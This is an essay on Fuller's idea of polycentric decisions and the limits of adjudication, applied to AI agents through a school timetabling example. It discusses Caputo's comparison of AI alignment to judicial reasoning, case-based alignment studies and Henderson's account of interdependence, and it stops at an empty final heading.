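# Polycentric Decisions by AI Agents and the Limits of Dispute Resolution

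## What a polycentric decision is and how it differs from a dispute

A polycentric decision is one whose parts depend on each other, so that changing one part changes the right answer for the others. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller established the term in legal thought in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), using it for problems he believed courts could not solve well by hearing the parties argue. Such problems now matter for artificial intelligence because people have begun to give AI systems scheduling, buying and budgeting tasks, while much of the writing on how those systems should behave takes the court as its model.

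Suppose a school asks an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, to move one teacher's chemistry class from Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning. The biology class is using the laboratory on Tuesday morning, so it has to move. Half the biology students play in the orchestra, which rehearses in the only slot that looks free. By the time the timetable works again, the agent has helped one person and slightly inconvenienced perhaps sixty others, most of whom asked for nothing. Changes to budgets and supply chains have similar effects. If a factory gets its parts a week sooner, they may well come out of another customer's delivery.

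The cellist's complaint about missing lunch could be treated as a dispute with the chemistry teacher, but the teacher did nothing to her, and a ruling in her favour would shift the burden to another student. Legal writers since Fuller have argued over whether such a problem is different in kind from a dispute or is a dispute that leaves unusually many matters unresolved. Applying their arguments to AI agents is an extension they did not make themselves.

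### Adjudication, from the litigant's side

Fuller defined adjudication by the part that affected people play in the decision, rather than by the presence of a judge, as most people would. On his account, adjudication is a way of deciding in which those affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Many people called judges do something else. The judge at a livestock fair, for example, is expected to rank the cattle impartially but owes their owners no hearing. Fuller's definition also implies that the judge must be impartial, because there is no point in arguing before someone who has already taken a side.

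The plainest version is in Fuller's 1962 paper on labour disputes, *Collective Bargaining and the Arbitrator*, which compares adjudication with two other ways of reaching a decision, each with its own guaranteed form of participation. Elections give people a vote, and contracts give them a chance to negotiate. A citizen may campaign with excellent arguments, but nobody has to listen, and a voter who falls asleep in front of the television has not failed in the way that a judge who sleeps through counsel's speech has.

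Fuller concluded from this difference that a judge has to justify a decision, while a trader or a majority does not. A farmer with too many potatoes trades some for onions because the trade suits both sides, and he would not understand a request to defend it on general grounds. The parties to a case can take part only by arguing, so their participation is a farce if the judge's decision ignores reasons. What they ask for must also rest on reasons. "Give me that" may be begging or a threat, while "I have a right to that" appeals to some principle by which other people can test the claim. Adjudication therefore needs a question that can be argued on principle, as well as a courtroom and a fair-minded judge.

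Nothing in this definition limits a case to two parties or to past events. The usual picture of a lawsuit is narrower, and the best-known description of it comes from the Harvard law professor Abram Chayes. Chayes (1976), in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation*, listed five features:

1. The lawsuit is two-sided ("bipolar" is his word). Two people, or two unified interests, oppose each other and the winner takes all.
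2. It looks back at a finished set of events, and asks whether they happened and what follows from them in law.
3. The remedy comes out of the right. If a defendant broke a contract, the plaintiff gets the money that performance would have brought; if the defendant caused an injury, the plaintiff gets the value of the damage.
4. It is a self-contained episode. The judgment touches only the parties, and once the judge has entered it the court's involvement is over.
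5. The parties start it and run it. They define the issues and dig up the facts, and the judge rules on the points of law that they raise.

Chayes admitted that the sketch was "no doubt overdrawn" and did not claim that judges had ever fully conformed to it. He drew it to argue that much litigation in the American federal courts no longer fit it. The sketch is still a useful description of what people tend to mean by settling a dispute, but the school timetable matches almost none of it. Nobody has broken a duty to the cellist that would determine how long a lunch she is owed. The agent is arranging next term, it acts without waiting for a complaint, and its decision affects many people besides whoever made the request.

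A decision can depart from Chayes's picture and still be simple. A court that decides in advance whether a planned fence would cross a boundary is looking forward, but the question isn't polycentric. A polycentric decision has some further feature, which Fuller explained mostly through examples.

### Paintings, prices and football players

Some easy cases pose a yes-or-no question, as when an employee claims a week's holiday under a labour contract and the company says the contract gives him none. In others, someone sues for $10,000 and the judge may award anything from zero to the full sum. There are thousands of possible awards, but as Fuller pointed out, they all lie along a single line, so each side knows whether to argue for a higher or lower one.

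One of Fuller's examples is the will of Lillian Timken, a wealthy widow who died in New York in 1959. She left a collection of paintings worth millions of dollars to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery of Art "in equal shares", without saying which museum should get which picture. Fuller observed that if the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may be less eager for the Cézanne and more eager for the Bellows. Where each picture goes therefore affects where every other picture should go. The possible divisions are scattered over what he called a checkerboard instead of lying along a line, and the best might be only a few moves from the worst.

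Suppose the Gallery values the Renoir at 10 and the Cézanne at 8, but the pair at only 12, because it already owns a good deal of French painting. The Metropolitan values either picture at 7. A judge who heard a separate case for each picture would give both to the Gallery, which wants each of them more, for a total value of 12. Giving the Renoir to the Gallery and the Cézanne to the Metropolitan would yield 17, so two rulings that each look right on their own produce the wrong result together. With only two pictures, the judge could fix this by taking the first ruling into account when deciding the second case. With twenty, there are 1,048,576 ways to divide them between the two museums, and an early award that looked sound may look wrong by the fifteenth picture.

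A decision is separable when its parts can be settled one at a time without loss. In the simplest separable case, the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the parts, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) and so on, and no choice about one part restricts the choices about the rest. Mrs Timken's will meets neither condition. The pictures affect each other's value because of the museums' tastes. The words "in equal shares" would tie the pictures together even if each had a fixed price, because whatever goes to one museum has to be balanced by what goes to the other. A limited sum of money ties choices together in this second way. In another of Fuller's examples, a union and a company agree that some jobs in a plant pay too little compared with others, and set aside a fund equal to a general rise of five cents an hour to correct this. A larger rise for one job leaves less for the others. If the two sides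 agree on some of the jobs but not on the whole structure, even those agreements lapse, and an arbitrator has to start again from the beginning.

The number of claimants does not determine whether a problem is polycentric. Dividing the paintings was a polycentric problem with only two claimants, and they were not even quarrelling. When the judge remarked on the difficulty, a museum's attorney replied, "We are good friends. We will work it out somehow or other." They then settled the division by agreement. By contrast, an airline that owes a fixed refund to each of four thousand passengers does not face a polycentric problem, because it can handle the claims in any order. Later accounts sometimes blur this distinction. *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) attributes to Fuller the rule of thumb that judicial error becomes more likely when an issue affects many parties. Fuller did think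 numbers were significant, but he said explicitly that they were not the fundamental point.

Fuller said this while discussing a hypothetical socialist state in which courts set all wages and prices after hearing argument. The courts would be too slow, but Fuller saw a deeper problem in how prices affect one another. A rise in the price of aluminium changes the demand for, and so the proper price of, thirty kinds of steel, twenty kinds of plastic and any number of woods and other metals, each with repercussions of its own. A rise of four cents a pound has different repercussions from a rise of three, and might even affect different people. The court would then have to know what price it would set before it could identify who should take part in the hearing.

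Fuller compared a polycentric decision to a spider web, where a pull on one strand spreads tension through the whole web in a complicated pattern. Doubling the pull will probably not just double the tensions, because a weak strand may snap and change the pattern. The web comparison adds a point that the paintings example does not make, which is that a small trial may be a poor guide to the effects of a larger change. For example, an agent that has moved one class without trouble has not learnt much about what would happen if it moved ten.

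The football team is the most everyday of the examples. Moving Jones from quarterback to left end changes how the other ten players should be arranged, so nobody would want to settle the line-up by hearing a lawyer argue for each player. Yet coaches pick teams every week, which shows that a polycentric decision need not be rare or especially hard when someone has the authority to make all of it at once.

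A polycentric decision also need not be arbitrary. In the 1962 paper, Fuller uses the example of a bridge. An engineer can give excellent reasons for the design as a whole, but there is no rational ground for saying, apart from the rest of the structure, that Girder A should meet Girder B at eighteen degrees. Because the reasons apply to the whole design, someone who may argue only about one girder has no basis for an argument. That is roughly why Fuller put such problems beyond the proper limits of adjudication, although he also held that polycentricity is often a matter of degree.

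These ideas predate the article's publication. According to the editorial note to *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller circulated a first version at Harvard in 1957, and the printed text follows one he used in class in 1961. Chayes wrote about fifteen years after that.

### The other meaning of "polycentric"

In recent AI research, the word "polycentric" mostly has a different sense. Both senses go back to *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. According to Aligica and Tarko, Polanyi credited the success of science to its polycentric organisation, in which researchers choose their own problems and no central authority directs them. Fuller brought the word into law, and the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom brought it into the study of government.

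In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom defines a polycentric order as one in which many independent elements adjust to each other under a general system of rules. He had in mind American metropolitan areas, with their overlapping cities, counties and special districts. Reformers called this chaos and wanted to merge them into one government. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St Louis and elsewhere. Aligica and Tarko report that places with a mixture of small, medium and large departments generally did better than cities with only one or two large ones.

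The Ostroms use "polycentric" to describe who holds authority, while Fuller uses it to describe the question being decided. Either kind of polycentricity can exist without the other. A football coach with sole authority still faces a polycentric decision, while fifty towns that each license their own dogs have polycentric governance but make hardly any polycentric decisions. Ostrom, following Polanyi, counts the courts as a polycentric order because judges and lawyers work independently under common rules. This is consistent with Fuller's view that courts are unfit for polycentric tasks, since the two use the word in different senses.

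Recent work on AI agents tends to use "polycentric" in the Ostroms' sense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines polycentric governance as governance that emerges from multiple independent participants instead of a central authority. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) describes simulations in which thirty agents, all running on the model GPT-6 Luna, could set up centres of authority, step down from them, and join or leave the groups around them. It calls a period polycentric when at least two groups of workable size coexist. This test counts centres, regardless of whether the agents' choices depend on each other in Fuller's way. It is safest to keep "polycentric decision" for the problem and "polycentric governance" for the institution.

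### Alignment, principals and outsiders

Alignment involves deciding how an AI system should act and getting it to act that way. Lawyers have found a way to contribute to the first task. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, points out that alignment researchers have to say what vague principles such as helpfulness and fairness mean in practice without excluding people with different outlooks on life, and that law faces the same two problems. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats "legal alignment" as an emerging field of research.

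A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent acts on. The term is used in the economics and law of agency, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies to AI agents. An outsider is someone who is affected by what the agent does but is not one of its principals. In the timetable example, the school is a principal and the cellist is an outsider. Even if the agent followed the school's instructions exactly, it would still be an open question whether it treated the cellist properly.

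Writers disagree about how far the model of a court helps with that question. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likens an AI model to a judge, who uses earlier decisions to respond to a new case. Fuller would leave heavily polycentric problems to a manager with authority over all the parts, or to agreement among the people concerned. Others reply that nearly every lawsuit has polycentric elements and that judges cope, so the difference is only one of degree. Chayes thought that courts had already changed enough to take on decisions with wide effects. Those who follow Polanyi and the Ostroms think that many independent decision-makers who bargain and adjust to each other will often do better than any single judge or manager.

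Much of this depends in practice on whether anyone can split a polycentric decision into two-sided disputes without losing anything, whether an AI system can find and hear the people it affects, and whether correcting mistakes one case at a time can keep up with effects that spread.

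## The case for treating an AI model as a judge

Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, compares AI models to judges step by step in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. The essay opens with an ordinary lawsuit, such as a negligence claim over a slip and fall or a suit for breach of contract. The judge finds the rules that apply and reads earlier decisions to see how other judges have applied them. She looks for a pattern in those decisions and extends it to the facts of her case. Her ruling on the legal question, called the holding, then becomes a precedent for later judges.

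Caputo compares a language model's training data to precedent and a user's prompt to a new case. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text. It then extends those patterns to the prompt, much as it would probably continue "Once upon a" with "time". Caputo calls the output "a kind of holding" because it turns a general pattern into one particular answer.

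Alignment matters when the patterns a model has learned leave the answer open or favor a bad one. Judges sometimes find that precedent supports several rulings equally well, and according to Caputo they then choose by considering justice, policy or principle. Developers face a similar choice among a model's possible answers. The most likely response to a request for an anthrax recipe may be the recipe, so developers train the model to prefer a different response, through narrower training called fine-tuning. Caputo compares fine-tuning to the few precedents that bear directly on a case, and pretraining to a judge's general background in language and ideas.

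The best reason to take the idea seriously is that lawmakers and AI developers both have to write rules for situations they cannot foresee. Caputo's shorter 2024 paper illustrates the problem with a famous example from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or an ambulance responding to a heart attack. Fuller added the case of an army truck placed in the park as a memorial. More definitions will not solve the problem, because it will sometimes be unclear how the words in them apply too. "Helpful" and "fair" are much vaguer than "vehicle", and nobody who writes them into a model's instructions can list every situation in which the model will have to apply them. Courts have long experience of making such rules workable. Each decision settles one doubtful point, and as decisions accumulate, people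 can predict how the next one will go.

The comparison has an obvious gap in that a model's answer to one user, unlike a precedent, does not normally bind it when the next user asks. Caputo's proposals for improving alignment are largely ways of supplying this binding force, by having people decide sample cases and feeding their decisions back into the system.

### Dworkin and the written constitution

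The essay pairs two legal theories with two methods of alignment. The first method, Constitutional AI, was developed by the company Anthropic and is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the original technique, people compare pairs of a model's answers and say which is better. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as people would. They then train the first model to produce answers that score well. In Constitutional AI, another AI system compares the answers, judging each pair against a written list of principles, the "constitution". Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service for its first constitution.

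According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Anthropic's researchers found that models trained this way were less harmful than models trained on human feedback alone, and more likely to explain a refusal instead of dodging the question. The researchers also tried a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. It worked surprisingly well, although a detailed list of principles gave more control over particular kinds of behaviour.

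Caputo compares this method to the theory of the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In a hard case, Dworkin's ideal judge first discards any reading of the law that fits too few past decisions, then picks from the remaining readings the one that shows the community's law in its best moral light. Caputo likens the test of fit to pretraining and the moral choice to training on a constitution. Caputo acknowledges that the match with pretraining is loose. Dworkin's judge rejects a reading that states no principle of justice, even if it fits the precedents, whereas a model in pretraining absorbs whatever patterns the text contains, including prejudices.

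Dworkin is more useful on what to do when principles conflict. He thought judges should mostly respect majority opinion, but much less when serious constitutional rights are at stake. Caputo wants AI constitutions to contain higher-order principles of this kind, partly because of an experiment in which Anthropic gathered principles from about a thousand members of the public. They split into two groups, which disagreed on questions such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. The majority's choices went into the constitution, and a model trained on it would apply them to everyone.

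Developers have since done more to rank their principles. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that Anthropic's original constitution gave little guidance on conflicts between its values, and that the company tried to correct this in its 2026 revision. OpenAI's equivalent document sets out a "chain of command" among rules. But even with a ranking, the model has to work out what each principle means, and it will do so from how people happened to use the words in its training data.

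### Sunstein and the library of cases

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distrusts grand principles for a related reason. He thinks they leave judges too free. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Sunstein argues that Justice Holmes reasoned from a general principle of public welfare without testing it against other cases it should have explained. An instruction to do what is good for humanity seems open to the same abuse.

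Sunstein thinks judges should reason by analogy from one concrete case to the next. People who disagree about principles can often agree about cases, and he calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. For instance, two people might agree that a website should treat a twelve-year-old differently from an adult, one because children cannot give real consent and the other because parents should make the decision.

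In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a procedure for alignment. They collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law, many of them from a Reddit forum for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that collects and sells data from its millions of users asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The researchers then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts considered five styles of response, from a warning that the question might break the rules to a detailed answer with facts, and explained what would make each appropriate. Their explanations yielded a set of "key dimensions", which for the game company included where it operated and whether any of its users were minors.

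The next step was to vary the original questions along those dimensions. GPT-4 rewrote the game company's question so that in one version its advertisers collected no data, in another they collected data separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. Under the proposed procedure, members of the public then correct unsuitable cases and rate the responses. The finished repository pairs each case with a judgment about how an AI system should respond, and a system given a new question can look for the nearest precedents.

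Raters judge how appropriate a response is to them, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. The rating questions don't cover harm to people who did not ask. In the game company's case, those people are the millions of players whose data is for sale. The experts' question about minors does bring the players into the case, so the method can account for outsiders when someone thinks to include them among the facts, but it has no step for identifying them.

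Caputo objects that the experts have too much influence. As Sunstein recognised, any two cases are alike in countless ways, so whoever decides which similarities count has already decided a good deal. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes a combined method in which the public makes that choice. Someone who endorsed "fairness" as a principle would see a range of concrete applications and mark those that matched what they meant. Where people with different principles chose the same outcome, developers would have an incompletely theorized agreement to build on. In the 2024 paper, Caputo notes that a language model asked to invent cases may stay close to a word's usual meaning and miss the doubtful ones, and that the idea still needs empirical testing.

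Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested the simpler claim that past decisions guide a decision-maker better than written rules do. The decision-maker, a person or a language model, had to decide whether to keep or remove a Reddit comment in one task and rate a social media post's toxicity from 1 to 5 in the other. For each new item, software found the fifteen past items with the most similar text, and the decision-maker marked each as a precedent or as not applicable. The outcomes of the chosen precedents then determined the decision. In a comparison condition, the decision-maker used the community's written guidelines instead.

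The table gives the improvement in accuracy over written rules, in percentage points. Accuracy here means agreement with the community's actual decisions or with group members' ratings.

| Community or group | People deciding | Language model deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters who had seen toxic content but not been targets of it | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters who had also been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
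| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | no significant difference | no significant difference |

These large gains depended on treating the precedents as binding. Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants for their own verdicts after they had looked through the same fifteen cases. In the four groups where binding precedent had helped, these free verdicts were not statistically significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the rules. On the AmItheAsshole forum, however, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on the rules, while binding precedents brought no significant improvement over the rules. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's moderators are unusually tolerant of doubtful posts, which may leave less for precedents to clarify.

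The experiment supports Caputo's view that cases can convey a community's standards better than general rules. However, both tasks were separable, since removing one comment does not change whether the next one should stay. The language model also used the cases when making each decision, without special training on them. When Caputo wrote the essay, the University of Washington team behind the case repositories had not yet used one to train a model.

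### The law as a minimum

Caputo's comparison is part of a wider field known as legal alignment, which studies how to design AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. Kolt and colleagues survey it and divide it into three lines of research:

- One uses the content of the law. A coding agent that builds a website would check licences and leave out copyrighted material that it had no permission to use, even if copyright law does not formally bind AI systems.
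- Another uses legal methods of interpretation, and Caputo's essay belongs here. Suppose a system has a standing instruction to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous social media account. It would consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction.
- The last uses legal institutions as a model for design. A financial assistant would follow the law of agency, so it would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask its user when the instructions were unclear.

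Caputo is one of the survey's two lead authors and began working with the Washington team after drafting the essay, so the agreement between these works is less independent than it may look.

There are good reasons to want AI agents that know the law. Much of its content consists of duties to strangers, so agents that complied with it would protect many outsiders. An agent that never committed fraud, negligence or unlawful discrimination would be better behaved than some existing systems. Judges also have methods for weighing competing interests, such as balancing tests and proportionality analysis, and Kolt and colleagues argue that alignment largely lacks an equivalent.

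Still, the survey describes legal alignment as only a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, meaning that it is necessary but not sufficient, because the law doesn't address many moral questions and contains only a small part of what a community values. In the school example from the previous section, the agent could obey every law and still produce a terrible timetable.

Kolt and colleagues do address some effects that arise when many AI systems interact. For instance, pricing systems may collude, and destructive competition between systems could bring down a market. If each system obeyed competition law, the authorities would have less need to step in case by case, provided the law covers the conduct. The survey also suggests that laws written for humans could slow AI systems down enough for people to monitor them.

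This reply works best when the harm comes from somebody breaking a rule. A shortage of parts can spread through a supply chain even when every buyer obeys the law. Kolt and colleagues recognise this difficulty in general terms, writing that lawmakers did not generally design existing laws for the "micro-decisions and actions of billions of AI agents", and that conduct which is harmless in a human may do damage at an AI system's speed or scale. They call for technical work and possibly for changes to the law. They discuss third parties mostly when considering which country's law an agent should follow.

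### Does the comparison need a dispute?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* opens with two lawsuits. Unlike the school timetable, both are two-sided disputes of the kind Chayes sketched. Caputo says in a footnote that the essay mostly has chatbots in mind because they were the common form of AI at the time, but that "the same format should apply to agentic AIs". Caputo's reason is that an agent's language model works as a kind of brain that directs its actions.

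Caputo's comparison does not depend on parties who argue against each other. If it did, that extension would fail, and the comparison would also fail for most chatbots, since a person who asks for advice is not in a dispute with anyone. Caputo's steps require a rule, some earlier applications of it, and a new situation that the rule does not clearly cover. An agent instructed to treat students fairly could easily have all three.

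Case-based alignment supports this reading, perhaps unintentionally. Caputo (2024) writes that law acquires its detail from "each factual dispute that forms a case", and that American federal courts may not give advisory opinions, which are rulings on legal questions outside a real dispute. Yet a case repository is mostly a collection of advisory opinions. GPT-4 makes up many of the cases, nobody's rights depend on the result, and nobody argues the other side. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other do include opposing sides, as a court does, but Caputo's argument doesn't depend on them.

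Most of this is not adjudication by Fuller's definition, because the people affected present no proofs or arguments. The raters who assess the responses are closer to his judge at the livestock fair than to a court. This does not refute Caputo, whose comparison of how judges and models interpret rules does not depend on Fuller's definition. But the comparison cannot rely on the reasons for trusting courts that come from the hearing, such as the chance to correct a mistaken fact before the decision.

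So the argument rests on interpretation and carries over to agents, though it is less clear how much interpretation can help them. Suppose earlier decisions about fairness show that no student should miss lunch more than once a week. This lets the timetabling agent rule out many bad timetables, but thousands of others may remain, and studying the word "fair" more closely is unlikely to show which of them is best. The agent also has to know how the classes, rooms and people fit together.

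The method for finding precedents also has a problem here. Chen and Zhang could search for similar cases by comparing texts because, in the settings they had in mind, a case's wording contains all its facts. But the wording of a request to move chemistry to Tuesday morning leaves out the rest of the timetable. The same request might have been harmless last term, when the laboratory was free, but this term it disrupts sixty people's week. The agent could add the whole timetable to the description of each case, but then few past cases would resemble the new one, at least until a great many had accumulated.

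Caputo comes closest to addressing outsiders when discussing pluralism. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that models absorb majority views from their training data, and that AI systems may crush minority views as they gain power. The remedies concern whose values shape the model, but people can lose from a decision without disagreeing about values. The cellist and the chemistry teacher may have the same idea of fairness, and the timetable may still suit only one of them. Dworkin helps a little more, because Caputo reads him as requiring judges to consider how a decision will affect society. An agent that did this would at least consider outsiders, though it would still need a way to trace the decision's effects.

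The last part of the essay is about agents that act for users. One might negotiate payments from advertisers whenever its user visits a website, for sums too small to be worth a person's time. Others could help people buy houses or attend local government meetings for them. Caputo is concerned with whether the agent knows its user's preferences and checks with the user when its instructions don't cover a situation. The essay cites research on alignment among many agents but does not examine how these agents would affect each other's users. If a thousand of them were bidding for houses in one town, each could serve its own user faithfully while raising prices for the others.

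Caputo also expects pressure to let AI systems run regulatory programmes or the Federal Reserve, or distribute welfare benefits, if they become better than people at these tasks. An interest rate affects borrowers, savers, employers and workers at once, and their responses affect one another. Caputo sees the main question about such tasks as how much human participation to preserve. The systems would have to be aligned with the people they act for and with humanity in general, but the essay does not explain how a judge's methods would help them set an interest rate.

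## Why Fuller and Henderson place such decisions outside adjudication

Fuller's main objection to having a judge set an interest rate is that it would undermine the hearing, however much economics she knew. Borrowers, savers and employers would all want to argue, but until she had a particular rate in mind, none of them could tell what they were arguing against. The risk of a bad decision is a less direct concern.

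### The argument from participation

To find out whether a task suits adjudication, Fuller asks whether the people it affects could still take part in a meaningful way by presenting proofs and arguments. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Adjudication is justified by the meaningful part it guarantees to affected people.
2. Their part is meaningful only if they have a defined issue to argue about.
3. In a polycentric task, each possible award has different repercussions, and a different award may affect different people.
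4. Until the judge has an award in mind, therefore, nobody can say exactly what the issue is or who should get a hearing.
5. So argument loses its object, and adjudication loses its justification, however able the judge is.

People expect fair and well-informed decisions from supervisors, teachers and parents as well as from judges, so these qualities cannot be what makes someone a judge. In the 1962 paper, Fuller distinguishes judges by the restraints they accept. A judge may not confer privately with one side, because the other side would not know what case it had to answer. Conferring privately with both sides doesn't solve the problem, because each would then depend on the judge's account of what the other had said.

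These restraints still allow an arbitrator to speak during the hearing. Nobody can "direct an effective argument into a vacuum", as Fuller puts it, so a wise arbitrator will tell the parties towards the end of the hearing which arguments she is struggling with.

A lack of standards is a different problem, and is enough by itself to make a case unfit for a court, because the parties have no principle to appeal to. Mrs Timken's will did supply a standard, "in equal shares", but the court would have had to set out an almost endless series of possible divisions and ask the museums to address each one. With twenty pictures and a minute for each division, the hearing would last about two years without a break.

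Fuller thought other ways of making decisions have limits, as courts do. An election, for example, is a good way to choose a president but a bad way to decide how to deploy troops against an attack.

The fourth step is the most open to challenge, because a judge can give the parties something definite to argue about by publishing a draft. Fuller considered this for the plant whose wage structure was out of balance. The arbitrator would hear both sides, issue a tentative award, and order the parties to show why it should not become final. Fuller worried that a complicated case might need a series of drafts, that workers who had seen a pay rise in one draft would resist losing it in the next, and that the argument might turn into bargaining in front of a very small audience. He preferred a single arbitrator who would show the proposed award to two advisers, one for each side, before making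 it final.

So Fuller thought that openly modified procedures could help with some polycentric tasks. The argument against adjudicating such tasks is strong for an ordinary hearing but weaker for one organised around a complete proposal. An AI agent might redraft a timetable in seconds, which would make the need for many drafts less of a problem, but it would not resolve the objection of a student who has seen a version that keeps her lunch hour free.

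### When a court tries anyway

Fuller expected three kinds of trouble when someone adjudicates a heavily polycentric problem, sometimes all in the same case. The most obvious is that the decision fails because unforeseen repercussions make it unworkable, and people ignore it or the judge has to revise it.

A lawsuit by the Belgian footballer Jean-Marc Bosman is a possible example. It led the European Court of Justice to strike down transfer fees for out-of-contract players moving between member states, and limits on how many players from other member states a club could field. The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had seen little reason to think that lifting the limits would leave home players a small minority in any league. He also expected big clubs to be willing to share revenue, since every club needs opponents. Dixon argues in *The Long Life of Bosman* that he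 was wrong on both points. In one day's Premier League matches in 2007, 61 players were English and 115 were not. Revenue sharing had also declined in real terms.

The case supports Fuller only in part. Thirty-five per cent is a minority, though perhaps not a small one, and Dixon admits to writing from an English perspective, about a rich league that imports players while some other countries export them. The ruling also stayed in force, and a footballer's freedom to change employers may be worth protecting whatever its effect on the league. The forecasts of how clubs would respond failed most clearly, and forecasting those responses is the part of the case most like setting the price of aluminium.

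Mistakes of this kind may also last. The 1962 paper quotes an arbitrator's impression that companies and unions seldom renegotiate a point once an award has settled it, even though they are free to. He admitted he had no statistics to support this. Fuller calls this tendency the award's "moral inertia" and suspects that people want to believe an impartial outsider has found the right answer.

Another problem arises when a judge sees the danger and drops the restraints of the hearing. He may test solutions in private meetings, consult people who took no part in the hearing, or guess at facts that nobody has proved. The wage case shows why this is tempting. An arbitrator could take a provisional wage scale to each side in turn and revise it until both accepted it, and the result might well be better than one he reached alone. But a new wage scale is partly a compromise among workers in the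 same union, and the workers who lost by it would not have seen the bargaining.

Private talks also bring in information that a judge should not use. Fuller imagines an arbitrator who is almost certain that a dismissed worker should get his job back. While exploring a settlement, the arbitrator learns that respectable people in the union would like the man gone because they regard him as an ambitious troublemaker, though they think he is probably innocent. If the talks fail, the arbitrator has to decide the case as though he had never heard this.

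Government agencies have had similar problems. Fuller thought the agencies most likely to fall short of judicial standards were those that allocated air routes or broadcasting channels. Critics also attacked agencies for being too much like courts. Boyer, in *Alternatives to Administrative Trial-Type Hearings*, reports the familiar complaint that deciding matters case by case was slow and repetitious, and adds that trial-type hearings occasionally seemed liable to collapse. Fuller's argument would predict both complaints, but we can't tell from them how often such hearings went wrong.

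Finally, the judge may keep the procedure and change the problem. Suppose a labour contract lets an arbitrator review promotions. He can hardly decide whether somebody else in the plant deserved Jones's promotion more, or whether Jones would have been better placed in a different job. In Fuller's example, he asks instead whether a worker who wants the higher grade is already doing the work that goes with it. In a real dispute of this kind, described in the 1962 paper, a union claimed that four men at General Electric were working above the grade the company had given them. Two sides can argue about that with evidence, but the arbitrator is no longer deciding who should have been given the better work.

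Dixon quotes Fuller's claim that adjudication solves a polycentric problem "only by grossly simplifying and distorting it". That seems too harsh for the promotion case, where the arbitrator does something useful and leaves the rest to the company. Recasting a problem as a smaller question does more harm when people mistake the answer for a solution to the larger one. If the school's agent handled the cellist's complaint by checking whether any rule guaranteed her a lunch hour, it might correctly find that none did, but this would not improve the timetable.

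### Henderson's fuel tank

Fuller's examples make polycentric problems easy to picture but do little to explain why some are harder than others. In *A Process Perspective on Judicial Review*, Cornell law professor James Henderson (2014) attributes a problem's difficulty to the number of variables and how far they depend on one another.

The example is a car's fuel tank. Its proper size depends on the car's mileage, weight and weight distribution, the space available, and safety. Suppose the car gets 30 miles to the gallon and the designers want it to go 360 miles on a full tank. Dividing 360 by 30 gives a 12-gallon tank. But if the extra weight of that tank cuts the mileage to 29, the car will go only 348 miles, so the tank has to be larger. A larger tank also affects the car's handling, and therefore its safety.

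Dependence that runs in one direction causes much less trouble. An engineer who wants to know how much weight a structure can bear may have to work out the strength of many components, but if she can determine each one in turn, their number only makes the problem longer. Henderson calls such problems unicentric. Their parts need not be strictly separable, since a later step may depend on an earlier one. In symbols, a court can cope if x₂ depends on x₁ and x₃ depends on both, but it has difficulty if x₁ also depends on x₃. A court can manage an ordinary claim for damages because the amount owed depends on whether the defendant is liable, while liability does not normally depend on the amount.

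Good legal rules often put questions into such an order before anyone goes to court. Henderson's example is a rule that people may act "reasonably" to defend their homes against attack. Over time, courts might make this more definite by asking whether the attacker reasonably appeared to threaten deadly force, whether the defender believed it, and whether the force used was more than seemed necessary. Each side can then bring evidence on each question, and if the answers favour the defender, he is entitled to win.

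Without such rules, a litigant has much less on which to base an argument. An employee whose contract promises a rise after two years can prove that she has worked two years and insist on the money. If nothing entitles her to a rise, she can only appeal to her employer's generosity, perhaps by describing her family's needs. Henderson borrows the example of the begging employee from Fuller and argues that vague standards of fairness or reasonableness put litigants in her position when the problem is complex. They can present facts and explain why a favourable result would be appropriate, but nothing they prove obliges the judge to agree.

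Henderson acknowledges that avoiding this has a drawback. Strict rules keep some claims out of court, and people with those claims would understandably rather plead under a vague standard than not be heard at all.

The theory also conflates two problems that Fuller distinguished, vagueness and interdependence. An order to pay "a fair sum" for a broken vase is vague but hardly polycentric, while a will that divides paintings "in equal shares" is less vague but much harder to carry out. More specific rules reduce vagueness, but they help with interdependence only if their drafters have already solved much of the problem, as Henderson says lawmakers must.

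Still, Henderson does not oppose the case-by-case reasoning that Caputo recommends for AI. He says judges built the common law in small steps, applying loose rules to facts that differed only a little from those in earlier cases. They almost never designed a complex body of rules all at once.

### Product design in the courts

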